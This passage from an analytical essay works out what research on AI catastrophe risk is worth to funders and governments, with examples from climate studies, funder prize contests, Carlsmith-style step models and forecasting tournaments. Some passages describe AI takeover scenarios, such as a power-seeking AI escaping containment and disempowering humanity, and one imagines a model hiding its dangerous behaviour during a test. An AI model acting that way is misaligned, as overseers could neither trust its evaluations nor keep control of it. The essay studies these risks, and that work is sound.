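This $w$ can be positive even if the research doesn't change which measure is best, and Barrett concludes that research can have a positive expected value even if the funder expects the best measure to stay the same. If research shows that the measure removes twice as much risk as the funder thought, $w$ equals the measure's whole cost, although the funder would have bought it anyway and received the same protection. Under the standard formula, which Brennan also uses in a commentary on Kousky and Cooke's *The Value of Information in a Risk Management Approach to Climate Change* (2012), such a finding is worth nothing.

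Oddly, Barrett's formula gives the information no value on average for the costly AI policy, which costs 15 and removes a tenth of the risk. The decision-maker expects the policy to remove 1.005 percentage points. If she learns that the high-risk account is right, it removes 2 points, and $w$ is $15 \times 2/1.005 - 15$, or about 14.9. If she learns that the low-risk account is right, $w$ is about −14.9, and the two cancel. The standard calculation gives 7.4, which comes entirely from the option of dropping the policy when the risk is low. A funder who ranks measures by cost-effectiveness never takes that option, because any measure that removes some risk ranks above doing nothing.

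The same cancelling happens whenever the research is certain not to change the funder's choice, because her present estimate is the average of the estimates she might hold later. So Barrett's remark about unchanged choices is true of particular findings but not of the research's expected value.

The $400 million therefore has to come from the rare runs in which the choice changes. Barrett put each run's sampled values directly into the formula. If he used the same values for "before" and "after", $w$ is exactly zero in every run where redirection stays the better buy. About ten of the 10,000 runs then account for the whole average, at roughly $400 billion each, and another set of random draws could easily give a noticeably different figure.

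In a run of this kind, the stockpile costs $1,800 billion, and the same protection at redirection's price per unit of risk would cost about $2,200 billion. The formula counts the difference as a saving, but nobody could make that saving, because most of the stockpile's protection is against dark comets, which redirection can't stop.

A standard calculation of the information's value would need a dollar value for averting a catastrophe, which Barrett leaves out. Neither measure is worth buying at $10 billion per catastrophe, and both are at an infinite value, whatever the research finds. Information about the risks is therefore worthless at either extreme, but it can be worth a lot in between. Shulman and Thornley's method implies that averting one certain catastrophe is worth about $646 trillion to the United States. The rough calculation below combines that figure with Barrett's ranges and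 assumes that each measure gives 30 years of protection.

Without nuclear war, the stockpile is never worth its cost. Redirection has an expected benefit of about $5.7 billion, less than its $7.5 billion cost, so the funder would buy neither. Perfect information is worth about $600 million to her because it might show that redirection is worth buying. This is close to Barrett's figure, but it comes from a different decision. With nuclear war included, the stockpile's expected benefit is about $3,600 billion, twice its cost, but there is about a one-in-three chance that its benefit is less than its cost. Finding out in time whether this is so would be worth about $260 billion, or 130 times what Barrett's formula gives.

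Brennan describes another way to value information without putting a price on catastrophe. If a government has already decided how much risk it will tolerate, information is worth the amount it is expected to save in meeting that target. Suppose the government wants to halve the risk from AI. One programme costs 15 and is certain to succeed, while another costs 5 and has an even chance of success. Without more information, the government must pay 15. If it can first learn whether the cheaper programme works, it pays 5 half the time and 15 otherwise, for an average of 10, so the information is worth 5.

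### What climate information is worth

Climate economists have put much larger figures on information. The transient climate response is the rise in global temperature after carbon dioxide has increased by 1% a year for 70 years, and the traditional range for it is 1 to 2.8 °C. *The value of climate change research* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2015) reports that Chris Hope found halving this range would be worth $10.3 trillion if governments could adjust emissions by 2020, and $9.7 trillion if they could do so by 2030. *The value of information about solar geoengineering* (Harding, Belaia and Keith, 2024) estimates that reducing uncertainty about solar geoengineering's effectiveness by a third by 2030 is worth around $4.5 trillion.

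Hope's figure is about a tenth of a year's world output, similar to the 7.4% ceiling for the costly AI policy. One reason it is so high is that governments can set emissions at any level, so even a modest revision of the estimate justifies some change in policy. Hope acknowledges that the information has this value only if governments adjust emissions when they receive it.

In *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems*, Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016) estimated the value of CLARREO, a proposed satellite mission that would measure the climate more accurately than existing satellites. In their model, emissions start out unrestrained. Once satellites show with 95% confidence that the planet is warming by at least 0.2 °C per decade, governments choose the best of four emissions paths, one of which leaves emissions unrestrained. CLARREO is valuable because it would reach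 that level of confidence sooner.

How much sooner the new satellites would trigger the decision depends on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If climate sensitivity is between about 3.4 and 4.7 °C, they would trigger it in 2040. The existing satellites would trigger it that early only if climate sensitivity were above 8.5 °C. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the improvement is worth $16.7 trillion if future costs and benefits are discounted at 2.5% a year, $9.0 trillion at 3%, and $1.07 trillion at 5%.

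They also tried fixing the response in advance. If governments must switch to the steepest emission cuts when the trigger comes, and the discount rate is 5%, the better satellites are worth about minus $1.2 trillion. At that rate the cuts cost more than the damage they prevent, so with earlier warning governments only start a bad policy sooner. Good's theorem doesn't apply because the governments aren't free to choose their response.

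Gradual learning is also worth less than immediate knowledge. *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty* estimates that, if warming must stay below 2 °C, full knowledge of climate sensitivity from the start is worth $5.87 trillion a year, while learning it gradually is worth $3.31 trillion. With a limit of 2.5 °C, full knowledge is worth less than a quarter as much, although the scientific question is the same.

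These calculations are possible because satellites and thermometers measure the warming that reveals climate sensitivity, and because doubling the length of the record cuts the uncertainty in the warming trend by a factor of about 2.8. Cooke and colleagues can therefore estimate before launch that learning will take 10 to 40 years, depending on how sensitive the climate is. No instrument measures the baseline probability of an AI catastrophe, and no formula predicts how long further observation would take to halve the disagreement about it.

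Even for climate, the timetable is less certain than the calculations assume. *High-resolution (1 km) Köppen-Geiger maps for 1901–2099 based on constrained CMIP6 projections* reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since given a likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C for the transient climate response. That looks like the halving Hope had in mind, but the range may not be comparable with the older one, because it is meant to contain the true value only about two times in three. *Solar cycle as a distinct line of evidence* (Li and Tung, 2023) notes that the spread between climate models has stayed at about 100% of their average for decades.

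### Paying for a change of mind

Funders of work on AI risk have directly offered money for better estimates. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes for published analysis that changed its views. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, supplied the starting estimates, which concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). The fund defined AGI roughly as AI able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

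| Proposition | Beckstead's estimate | Estimate that would win $500,000 | Estimate that would win $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential through loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

The Future Fund also offered smaller prizes, including $200,000 for a new standard reference on one of the questions or a standard critique of the fund's position. A panel of superforecasters could recommend further awards, as a check on the fund's own judges. Then FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned. In a note added to the announcement, Beckstead said the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid.

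The $500,000 thresholds show roughly how far the fund thought its estimate would have to move before its grants changed much. An argument that moved the first estimate from 15% to 10%, or to 30%, would have won neither of the large prizes. The fund explained that large changes would have much clearer consequences for its work but would also be easier to recognise, so the 7% and 35% thresholds do not reflect only the point at which its grants would change.

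The fund's figures can still be compared with the running example. If the 15% also applies to AGI that arrives later in the century, multiplying it by the 60% chance of AGI by 2100 gives an overall risk of 9%, close to the decision-maker's 10.05%. Proof of the low-risk account would lower the conditional estimate to about 0.2% and win $1.5 million. Proof of the high-risk account would raise it to about 33%, just below the threshold for the $500,000 prize. AI was already one of the fund's top priorities, so it makes sense that only a large increase in the estimate would change its plans.

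The prizes show only that the fund thought the information was worth at least the amount on offer. The fund said that better answers might affect how it spent "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". Even if only $100 million were at stake, the largest prize would be 1.5% of it.

A prize solves one problem with buying information, which Brennan traces to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Buyers can't tell what information is worth to them until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay. The Future Fund dealt with this by promising to pay after reading the argument. But it tied the largest sums to a change of mind, whereas the value of commissioning research is an average over all its possible results. The 80% study in the running example is worth 3.4 beforehand, although half the time its result would leave the decision-maker's plan unchanged. A researcher who expected to find the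 fund's estimate about right could have hoped for a reference prize at most.

Readers of the announcement argued about whether smaller changes should earn something. One wanted the fund to pay in proportion to the size of the change, because under its rules, if two essays together pushed the estimate past a threshold, only the second would win. Another replied that a change a tenth as large is worth only about a hundredth as much, because it affects a tenth as many grants and improves each a tenth as much. De Lara and Gossner's result about adjustable insurance has the same form. If value grows with the square of the size of the change, moving the first estimate from 15% to 75% would be worth nine times as much as moving it from 15% to 35%, though the prize was only three times as large.

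Another reader objected that the contest left out arguments about tractability, or how far money can reduce the risk. This seems right. For the costly policy, learning whether it works was worth slightly more than learning $p$. An essay showing that the fund's grants had no effect would have mattered to the fund even if its estimate of the risk stayed at 15%.

Open Philanthropy, another large funder of work on AI risk, ran a smaller contest the next year without fixed thresholds. It offered six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, totaling $225,000, for essays on when AGI would arrive or how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Judges gave two thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed their beliefs and one third to whether it clarified the underlying concepts. An essay could win without changing anybody's central estimate, for example by showing what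 further research would be useful. The contest drew 135 submissions, and there was a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The winners received the full $225,000 (Good Ventures, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, 2023).

The judges' starting estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ran from about 5% to about 50%. The Future Fund would have paid $500,000 to have its own estimate moved past either of two thresholds. The judges' range extends past both, so the staff of one funder already disagreed by more than either move required.

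## Is the probability well enough defined to be improved?

Staff at a single funder put the same risk anywhere from 5% to 50%, perhaps because no evidence constrains the estimate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this is true of estimates across the field. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic only by using past frequencies, a model or judgement, and that all three fail for AI. If they are right, there may be no well-defined probability for research to improve.

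### Frequencies, models and judgement

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. The choice of class always depends partly on intuition. For car accidents, it might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

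A good model can make it possible to estimate the probability of an event that has never been recorded. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from these to estimate how often larger ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power human-level AI would need, based on guesses about the brain. The assumptions behind these estimates are much less well supported, and the estimates don't address loss of control.

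The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament spent months trying to persuade one another. Even so, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and at least a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation, such as an AI that cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone. They add that a good record on other questions doesn't show that such estimates are reliable, because scoring rules barely penalise people who overstate very rare risks.

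They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. Another of their reasons is that scoring rules lead a forecaster with a wide range in mind to report its mean, whereas her "true belief" might be closer to the median. This reason is weaker because, as Howard showed, the mean is the right number to act on, so it is the one policymakers need.

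Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether it matters if policymakers believe the risk is 1% instead of 0.01%. Going by the break-even figures calculated earlier for four AI measures, it does. None of the four is worth its cost if the risk is 0.01% per decade, but all except the long pause are worth it if the risk is 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from legitimacy is harder to answer with arithmetic. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government needs both an accurate number and reasons it can explain. A legislature could count the loss of legitimacy as a further harm of the policy. If it thought this loss was as bad as the costly policy's cost of 15, the total would double and it would reject the policy. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can quantify this loss.

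A reader of the essay raised a different problem, that the baseline may be unclear. For asteroids, the baseline is what happens if nobody intervenes. For climate change, it is what people emit when they have no reason to cut back. But AI companies try to make their products controllable as part of ordinary business, so there is no natural "no safety work" case to measure against.

Defining the baseline as the chance of catastrophe without one particular policy avoids part of this problem, because the estimate still includes everything else that companies and governments would do. But forecasters have to estimate that chance, not the overall chance of catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 20% without a pause and 10% with it, and a forecaster thinks there is an even chance of a pause. If she is asked only how likely a catastrophe is, she should say 15%. A government that used 15% as the baseline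 and assumed that a pause would halve it would undervalue the pause by a quarter.

### Deciding without a number

Defenders of forecasting reply that policymakers rely on probabilities even when they don't state them. A legislature that weighs costs against benefits and turns down the costly policy is acting as if $p$ were below 7.5%. If it says so, others can dispute the figure and later check whether it changed as evidence came in. Describing the risk only in words can hide important disagreements. Two ministers might both call it "low" when one means 0.1% and the other 5%. Both would reject the costly policy without noticing that they disagree about the cheap one, which breaks even at 0.5%.

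Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of numbers causing confusion. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, which bewildered experts. But without the number, the experts could not have seen how far her idea of optimism was from theirs.

The reply shows less than it may seem to, because a choice shows only which side of a threshold someone's probability is on. That can be enough for a yes-or-no decision. Someone who can't say whether $p$ is 1% or 3% can still confidently reject the costly policy if both are below the threshold. She can't do so if the range she finds credible includes the threshold, as it does for anyone who takes both accounts of AI risk seriously.

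Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast of their own when they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Another reader pointed out that, if forecasts in this field are unreliable, this one must be too. The possibility that restrictions would increase risk still deserves study. Suppose the costly policy is equally likely to remove 30% of the risk or to add 10% to it. On average it removes 10% of the risk, so the decision-maker adopts it and expects to gain 5.1. If she could learn the effect first, she would adopt the policy only if it reduced the risk. She would then gain 45.3 half the time, for an expected gain of about 22.7. Learning the effect is worth the difference, about 17.6, which is more than twice as much as learning $p$.

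Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that policy should aim to reduce uncertainty. They don't expect experts to reach a consensus, because the two camps have different worldviews. But they want governments to fund research on neglected questions, such as how attackers actually use AI, and to monitor how AI is used and how it fails. They also want officials to tell researchers what kinds of evidence they could act on, and to count the evidence a policy would produce as one of its benefits. For example, releasing a model openly lets more people study its risks, while keeping it proprietary may make its use easier to monitor.

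Much of this evidence would concern present harms and the effects of policies. But the essay also discusses the fear that an AI will pursue a badly specified goal until it causes a disaster. It calls this risk "speculative", and says research could help show whether the assumptions behind it hold for real systems. This concession is important because if research can test the assumptions, it can change the estimated probability, even if nobody can calculate that probability precisely. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, objects to treating speculative risks as a separate, lower-priority category.

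Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can list all the harms AI might cause, so the difficulty begins before anyone assigns a probability. They propose that teams write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters estimate each one's probability and cost, with the two groups working separately and repeating the exercise. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one scenario, insurers must estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

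This difficulty affects some estimates more than others. "Human extinction caused by AI" is a clear enough outcome even if it could happen in ways nobody has imagined. But an analyst who adds up the probabilities of only the ways she can think of will get a total that is too low, unless she has overestimated the ones she included.

### Separating ignorance from probability

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting ignorance separately. He imagines that you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your "Belief" in a star is 1/6. At most four could have one, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If you judge by the faces you have seen, the probability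 is 1/3.

For an AI catastrophe, Lohn asks for three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$) and ignorance ($I$). Belief is $C$ and Plausibility is $C + I$. He calculates the probability from the first two numbers alone:

$$p = \frac{C}{C+N}.$$

Two very different states of mind can then give the same probability.

| $[C, N, I]$ | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
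|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 0.25 / 1 = 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.001 / 0.004 = 25% |

Someone in the first state thinks she knows everything relevant and that the rest is chance. Someone in the second has almost no evidence either way. The 25% is the concerned group's estimate in the debate used as the running example. The sceptics' estimate was about 0.1%, and Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe. The sceptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe (the second number) and how much is unknown (the third).

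The second state leaves far more to find out than the first. For example, suppose a new study gives weak evidence against catastrophe, [0, 0.1, 0.9]. Dempster's rule, one of the methods Lohn describes for combining independent evidence, multiplies the two sets of weights, discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. In the first state, the probability falls only from 25% to 23%. In the second, $C$ becomes about 0.0009 and $N$ about 0.1026, so the probability falls to 0.9%. An equally weak study pointing the other way would raise the probability to 27% in the first state and 97% in the second.

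The first person would adopt the costly policy whatever the study found, so the study is worth nothing to her. The second would drop the policy after a reassuring result and save about 13.3% of a year's world output. If her current estimate of 25% is the average of the estimates she might hold after the study, she must expect a reassuring result with a 75% chance, which makes the study worth about 10% of a year's world output.

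But such weak evidence shouldn't move anyone from 25% to 97%. It does here because the formula ignores $I$, so the second person's 25% is based on less than half a per cent of the total weight. She could just as reasonably divide her ignorance equally between the two outcomes. Her probability would then be 49.9%, the studies would move it to about 45% or 55%, and neither would change her decision. Her large share of ignorance means she has a lot to learn, but the value of a particular study depends on how she turns that ignorance into a probability.

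Lohn acknowledges that different ways of combining evidence can give strange and conflicting results, and that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to elicit accurately as probabilities. He recommends that policymakers keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against it.

People can make the same distinction with ordinary probabilities if they state what they are unsure about, as the decision-maker does when she traces her 10.05% to two rival accounts.

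### Breaking the probability into steps

Another way to find where the ignorance lies is to divide the route to catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in the Future Fund's contest, uses a six-step model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on AI systems that seek power. Its survey covered 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents estimated the probability of each step assuming that AGI exists and that the earlier steps have happened.

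| Step | Average of all answers | Average of experts' answers |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI, which does what its makers intend, is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI gets the opportunity to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
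| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The essay then reports 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six together. The risk was below 3% in just over half of them and 50% or more in about 5%. The geometric mean was 1.6%, which the essay presents as its best estimate of the risk.

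That is the wrong number to act on, for the same reason that averaging the two accounts on a logarithmic scale was a mistake. Suppose a simpler model has two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the steps are independent, their product is equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The geometric mean of these values is 9%, but the ordinary mean is 25%, the same as multiplying the two average probabilities of 50%. Uncertainty about independent steps therefore doesn't change the mean. The decision-maker would reject the costly policy at 1.6%, but at 18.7% she would adopt it and expect to gain about 22.

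The geometric mean also depends on whether we model the steps to catastrophe or the steps to survival. Suppose humanity survives only if two things go right, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The geometric mean for survival is then 9%, so uncertainty seems to make catastrophe more likely, whereas in the first model it seemed to make catastrophe less likely. The ordinary mean isn't biased by which outcome needs several steps.

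The essay's conclusion about learning is much better. It is that the spread of possible risks matters more than the headline figure, and that funders should pay to find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. The essay's simulations support this if we take them at face value. In half of them the risk is below 3%, and the costly policy's benefit is then less than 6% of a year's world output. Someone who knew she was in such a world would save at least 9% by dropping the policy. Since the chance of being in one is a half, that saving alone makes the knowledge worth more than 4.5% of a year's world output, or several trillion dollars. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* also gives a figure in trillions, for the money people would save on protection they turned out not to need.

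But the simulations describe disagreement among 42 people, and research might not show which of them is right. The simulations also assume that the steps are independent, and the essay calls its method "incredibly brittle" if they are not. In the two-step model, suppose that the probabilities are either both low or both high. Their product is then 1% or 81%, and its mean rises from 25% to 41%. The probabilities for AI could easily be linked in a similar way, because a system whose goals are hard to control may also be hard to contain.

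The essay gives two answers about which step is most worth studying. Its analysis compares simulations with a risk below 3% to those above 35% and points to the fifth step, containment (whether people could stop a misaligned AI from taking over). Its summary and conclusion instead describe the second step, whether alignment turns out to be easy, as the best early sign of whether the risk is low or high.

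To decide on the costly policy, we should ask which step could bring the overall risk below 7.5%. If the other averages stay the same, the containment step would have to fall from 57% to about 23%, or the alignment step from 73% to about 29%. The better step to research is the one whose estimate is more likely to fall that far, and we can't tell which that is from the survey. Experts and other respondents disagree most about containment. Using the experts' answer for that step alone raises the total from 18.7% to 24.9%, which is a little over half of the gap between the two groups' overall estimates. The essay says the disagreement about containment explains almost all of that gap, which is too high.

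The structure of the model affects these results too. The third step leaves out cases in which somebody deliberately tells an AI to do something catastrophic. Someone who also wants to prevent those cases would drop the step, which raises the total to about 30% if the later steps stay equally likely. The model also considers only one AGI. If two AGIs each had an independent 57% chance of escaping containment, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 82%. When the essay merged some of Carlsmith's steps, leaving four, the geometric mean hardly changed, but very low risks became less common.

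### When the belief is a range

All these calculations assume that the decision-maker can say how likely each account is. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, she may be able to say only that the risk is between 0.1% and 20%. Decision theorists call such a belief an imprecise probability.

Many people dislike acting on beliefs of this kind. Someone offered a choice between Lohn's half-seen die and an ordinary die with exactly two stars might prefer the ordinary die whether they are betting for or against a star. No single probability of a star on the half-seen die can explain both choices, since the first suggests that it is below 1/3 and the second that it is above. Daniel Ellsberg described this pattern, now called ambiguity aversion, in 1961, using urns of coloured balls.

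Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized it in 1989. Under their rule, the decision-maker works out the expected result of each option under every probability in her range, then picks the option whose worst expected result is best. In the running example, the worst case for either option is a risk of 20%. Without the costly policy, the expected loss is then 400% of a year's world output. With the policy, it is 360% plus the policy's cost of 15%, or 375%, so she adopts the policy.

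Perfect information about which account is right is worth nothing to her. It would save her money if the low-risk account were right, but her worst case would still be 375. Suppose instead she puts the probability of the high-risk account between 25% and 75%. The information is then worth 3.7, half as much as when she gave the accounts equal odds. She values it less because she judges it as if the high-risk account had a 75% chance of being right, which leaves only a 25% chance that the information will save her from a needless policy.

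Evidence can even make a range wider, an effect statisticians call dilation. Suppose she is confident that the two accounts are equally likely, so that $p$ is exactly 10.05%. Researchers test a model for dangerous behaviour, but she doesn't know how to read the result. A pass could mean that the low-risk account is right, or that the model hid what it would do and the high-risk account is right. She can say only that the straightforward reading has between a 20% and an 80% chance of being correct, whichever account is true. After either a pass or a failure, the probability of the high-risk account could then be anything from 20% to 80%, so her estimate of $p$ spreads from 10.05% to a range of 4.1% to 16.0%.

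This can give her a reason to refuse free information. Suppose a policy costs 25, measured in percent of a year's world output, and removes a tenth of the risk, so that it breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 12.5%. Today she rejects it, because its expected benefit is 20.1. After the test, whatever the result, she will act on the worst case of 16.0%, where the benefit is 32, and adopt it. By her present estimate that would be a mistake costing 4.9, so she would pay up to that much not to see the free result. Good's theorem shows that this cannot happen to someone with a single probability, for whom a free test is at worst useless.

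She could avoid the problem by choosing a complete plan before the test and sticking to it, since one possible plan is to ignore the result. But once she has seen the result, her rule will require her to abandon the plan. Knowing better how to interpret the test would also help. If she learned that the straightforward reading was right 80% of the time, the test would be equivalent to the 80% study from the running example, and would be worth 3.4 to her in deciding on the policy that costs 15.

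### Policies for the whole range

Another way to handle the range is robust decision-making, which means looking for policies that do tolerably well wherever in the range the truth lies. One method is to limit regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. Adopting the costly policy gives a regret of 14.8 if the low-risk account is right, and rejecting it gives a regret of 25 if the high-risk account is right. If the policy can be scaled down in proportion, adopting about 63% of it limits the regret to 9.3 whichever account is right.

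Someone who hedges like this may have more to gain from research, because she avoids a large mistake by accepting a moderate one whichever account is right. If the accounts are equally likely, her partial policy has an expected gain of 3.2, compared with 5.1 for the full policy. Learning which account is right would raise either figure to 12.5, so the research would be worth 9.3 to her, compared with 7.4 if she had chosen the full policy.

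Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their main proposal is resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage. They think early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government would be useful whatever happens with AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2026, they again put resilience ahead of restrictions on AI companies. Their examples of resilience include screening synthetic biology orders better and helping hospitals and schools find security flaws.

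Some of their other proposals fail their own test. They support open release of models because it spreads power and strengthens defences, but they accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice makes sense only if governments can learn in time which kind of future they are in.

Adopting measures that help at every level of risk also doesn't settle whether to adopt more expensive ones. Suppose a resilience programme costs 3, brings 4 in everyday benefits such as fewer cyberattacks, and removes 4% of the AI risk. It is worth adopting at any value of $p$. Afterwards, the risk is 19.2% on the high-risk account and just under 0.1% on the low-risk account. The costly policy is still worth adopting only if the high-risk account is right, and knowing which account is right is still worth 7.4.

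## Has debate over the number changed anyone's estimate?

The cheapest way to look for the right account of AI risk is to have people who believe different accounts debate each other. If the side with the better reasons usually won, a debate would work like the 80% study in the running example and cost much less than laboratory research. Since 2022, three projects have recorded what people thought before and after they argued or heard the arguments.

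### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular dangers. They had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The same groups' medians were 12% and about 2% for an AI catastrophe, including extinction, that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

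Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two sides have since been about equally accurate on short-range questions, so an outsider can't use their records to decide which side to believe.

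Some participants blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and then waiting more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another doubted that he had ever changed his mind in a comment thread. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. These problems may have made the tournament a poor test of debate.

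### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to give debate a better chance of changing people's estimates. They used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

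Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. The sceptics read background material and questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The two had to summarise each other's position and then look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates.

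The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophes include extinction and a collapse of population or output that lasts at least a million years.

| | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
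| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics didn't move in a consistent direction. Five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the group's median rose while its mean fell. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but their reasons mostly don't suggest that argument persuaded them. Three credited the way governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4, and one of these three had halved an estimate of 60%. Another participant had reclassified some bad outcomes as an AI takeover that fell short of existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Only the sixth cited anything like an argument about the danger itself, having learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived.

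Participants who lowered their estimates because they now expected regulation hadn't necessarily come to think AI less dangerous. Their new estimates would also be too low to use as a baseline for judging that regulation, because they already include its expected effect.

Someone who gave the two medians equal weight would have started at 12.55% and finished at 10.06%. Both estimates are above the costly policy's break-even point of 7.5%, so she would have adopted it either way. The eight weeks would have changed her decision only on a policy costing between about 20% and 25% of a year's world output.

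### Did they understand each other?

Critics of the tournament had suspected that the superforecasters never understood the case for concern. To check this, Rosenberg and colleagues ended the project by asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group described the sceptics' case much as the sceptics did: extinction would need many things to go wrong, killing everyone is very hard, the arguments for expecting extinction are mostly theoretical, and people have controlled dangerous technologies before. The sceptics could also explain the concerned group's arguments that AI was progressing faster than expected, that nobody knew how to make a powerful system reliably pursue its makers' goals, and that competition discouraged caution.

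One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on the group's own list, that avoiding extinction would need many things to go right. Each side thought the other's outcome depended on many things happening. That can produce an enormous gap between people's estimates even when they are equally unsure about every step. If six independent things each have an even chance of happening, the risk of catastrophe is 1.6% if catastrophe needs all six and 98.4% if survival does.

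People can also repeat an argument without grasping its force. Three of the concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues claim only "moderate evidence" that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem, which seems about right.

### Would events before 2030 settle it?

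Perhaps the two sides disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For each of the most promising, participants estimated how likely it was to come true, usually by 2030, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it did.

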